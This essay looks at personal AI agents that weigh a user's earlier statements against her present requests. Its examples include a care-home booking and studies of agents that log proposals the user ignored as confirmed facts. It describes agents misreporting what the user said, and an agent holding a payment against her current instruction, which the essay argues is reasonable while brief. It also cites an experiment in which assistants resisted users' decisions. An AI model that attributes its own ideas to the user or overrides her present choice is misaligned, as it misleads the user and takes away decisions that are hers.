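Gemini would find 1.7 more conflicts than GPT-5.4-mini but raise 20.7 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra conflict. Switching to it could be worthwhile for deposits of 2,000 euros but not for lunch reservations. The choice also depends on how the agent delivers warnings, because a line in the evening report takes a few seconds to read, whereas a question interrupts the user and adds to approval fatigue.

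Even a warning that is probably false can justify holding a payment. If she would reject any home that broke her condition, the waiting rule would have the agent hold her non-refundable deposit once the chance of a real conflict reached about 5%, and a 30% chance is far above that.

Good agents do not need to ask many questions. Among the 17 models that Liu tested, those that served the user best tended to ask the fewest unnecessary questions, partly because the weakest models kept repeating themselves. A simple rule-based program got every booking right without asking any unnecessary questions, but it had the advantage of a fixed vocabulary linking the user's requirements to each option's features. Similarly, an automatic check of the driving time would need her condition stored as a number of minutes, alongside her own words.

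### Does the earlier statement or the present one count?

Suppose the agent has found a real conflict and cannot ask her about it. The case for giving weight to what she said in March goes like this:

1. In March she stated deliberately that her father must live near her brother.
2. This morning she typed one line and did not mention the condition.
3. People often leave out what they take for granted, so her silence is weak evidence that she has dropped it.
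4. Without an answer from her, the agent should do what she most probably wants.
5. So it should treat the condition as still in force until she says otherwise.

Premise 3 weakens over time. Her brother may have changed jobs, or her father's health may now matter more than visits. Some statements go out of date much sooner than a condition on a care home. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports that users of AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) complained about outdated information. One user's companion still brought up a cold from weeks earlier, and another user thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood.

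One objection to these agents is that users have the authority to decide differently from what they said earlier, and they don't owe their software an explanation for changing their minds. An agent that keeps bringing up old statements can also hold people to an outdated picture of themselves. One user of an AI companion complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded."

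The objection is right about authority, but the argument requires only that the March statement is evidence of what she wants now. If she reads the reminder and replies, "I know, book it anyway", the agent should book the home. Until then, she has not used her authority to drop the condition. If she had promised her brother that their father would live nearby, changing her mind would not free her from the promise, but she would have to settle that with her brother. An agent may remind her of a promise but should not enforce it.

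Some people want their earlier decisions to overrule their later ones. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released when he heard the Sirens. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster made this the model of *self-binding*, in which a person changes something in the outside world now to make a particular later choice more likely. In psychiatry, a *Ulysses contract* is an advance instruction in which a patient agrees, while well, to treatment she expects to refuse when ill.

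Ulysses and the patient both foresaw a specific change in themselves, expected to judge badly after it, and asked other people to hold them to their earlier decision. The woman did none of this in March, when she only stated what she wanted.

When the user is present, a reminder of what she said earlier leaves all her options open, and she can dismiss it in a second. But if she is away and the agent holds a payment until evening because of something she said in March, that statement binds her for an afternoon, although she never asked for that. The delay is still reasonable because it is short and a wrong payment would be expensive, but it should end as soon as she answers.

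The wording of a reminder may affect whether the user feels free to ignore it. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), 360 people managed a $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to possible partners. After sending the letter, they all decided to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation. The assistant followed one of six scripts, which ranged from compliance to hard resistance. In one script, it asked whether they wanted its view or preferred to go ahead, and gave advice based on their shared history only if they chose to hear it.

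That script is a good model for a reminder because the user decides whether to discuss the past. But these participants had deliberately reversed an earlier decision and signed a statement giving the reason, whereas the woman forgot to repeat a condition. To test reminders for people like her, researchers would need participants who had forgotten something they once asked for, including some who were away while the agent worked. The researchers should also ask participants a week later whether they were glad of the reminder.

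### Statements that the user never made

A reminder can do harm if the user never said what the agent attributes to her. Agents often store summaries of conversations, and these can include the agent's own ideas.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents distinguish what they know about a user from what they and the user have established. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. One user accepts, and another moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it for the first user and check with the second. Across four models and several memory systems, agents handled both users correctly in at most 23% of such pairs.

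Chen and colleagues also looked at the stored notes of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

The same could happen with the care home. Suppose the agent suggested to the woman in March that it should look only at homes near her brother, and she replied with a question about fees. The agent stored the note "Father must live near brother". Months later, it tells her that her request contradicts what she said earlier. She may well believe it, since people often mistake an AI's idea for their own. She could then turn down a good home because of a condition she never set.

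Rewording what she said can cause similar damage. If she wrote "close enough for my brother to visit after work" and the agent stored "within 30 minutes", it would object to a home 35 minutes away, even though her brother would happily drive there.

When an agent points out a contradiction, it should quote the user's earlier statement exactly, with the date and the message she was answering. That message matters because "yes, fine" is unclear without the question. If the agent has no statement to quote, it should not claim that she said anything. It can tell her, for example, that it suggested a condition in March and she did not reply.

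An agent that keeps the user's exact words can still make mistakes if it ignores who said what. Even with the entire conversation, agents handled no more than 14% of the pairs correctly, and the evidence they needed was available in most of the cases they got wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and which part of the conversation shows this. A separate check consults the ledger before any consequential action. With the entire conversation available, the share of pairs handled correctly rose from 6% to 56% for one model and from 13% to 49% for another.

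That is a large improvement, although the agents still got about half of the pairs wrong. The test conversations also made it clear whether the user had accepted a proposal, but real conversations often don't. In a collection of real chats, users gave no response to 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they agreed. Keeping a ledger does not settle whether silence or implicit acceptance counts as consent. If the condition could later affect where her father lives, the agent should ask her in March whether she means it, and store her reply.
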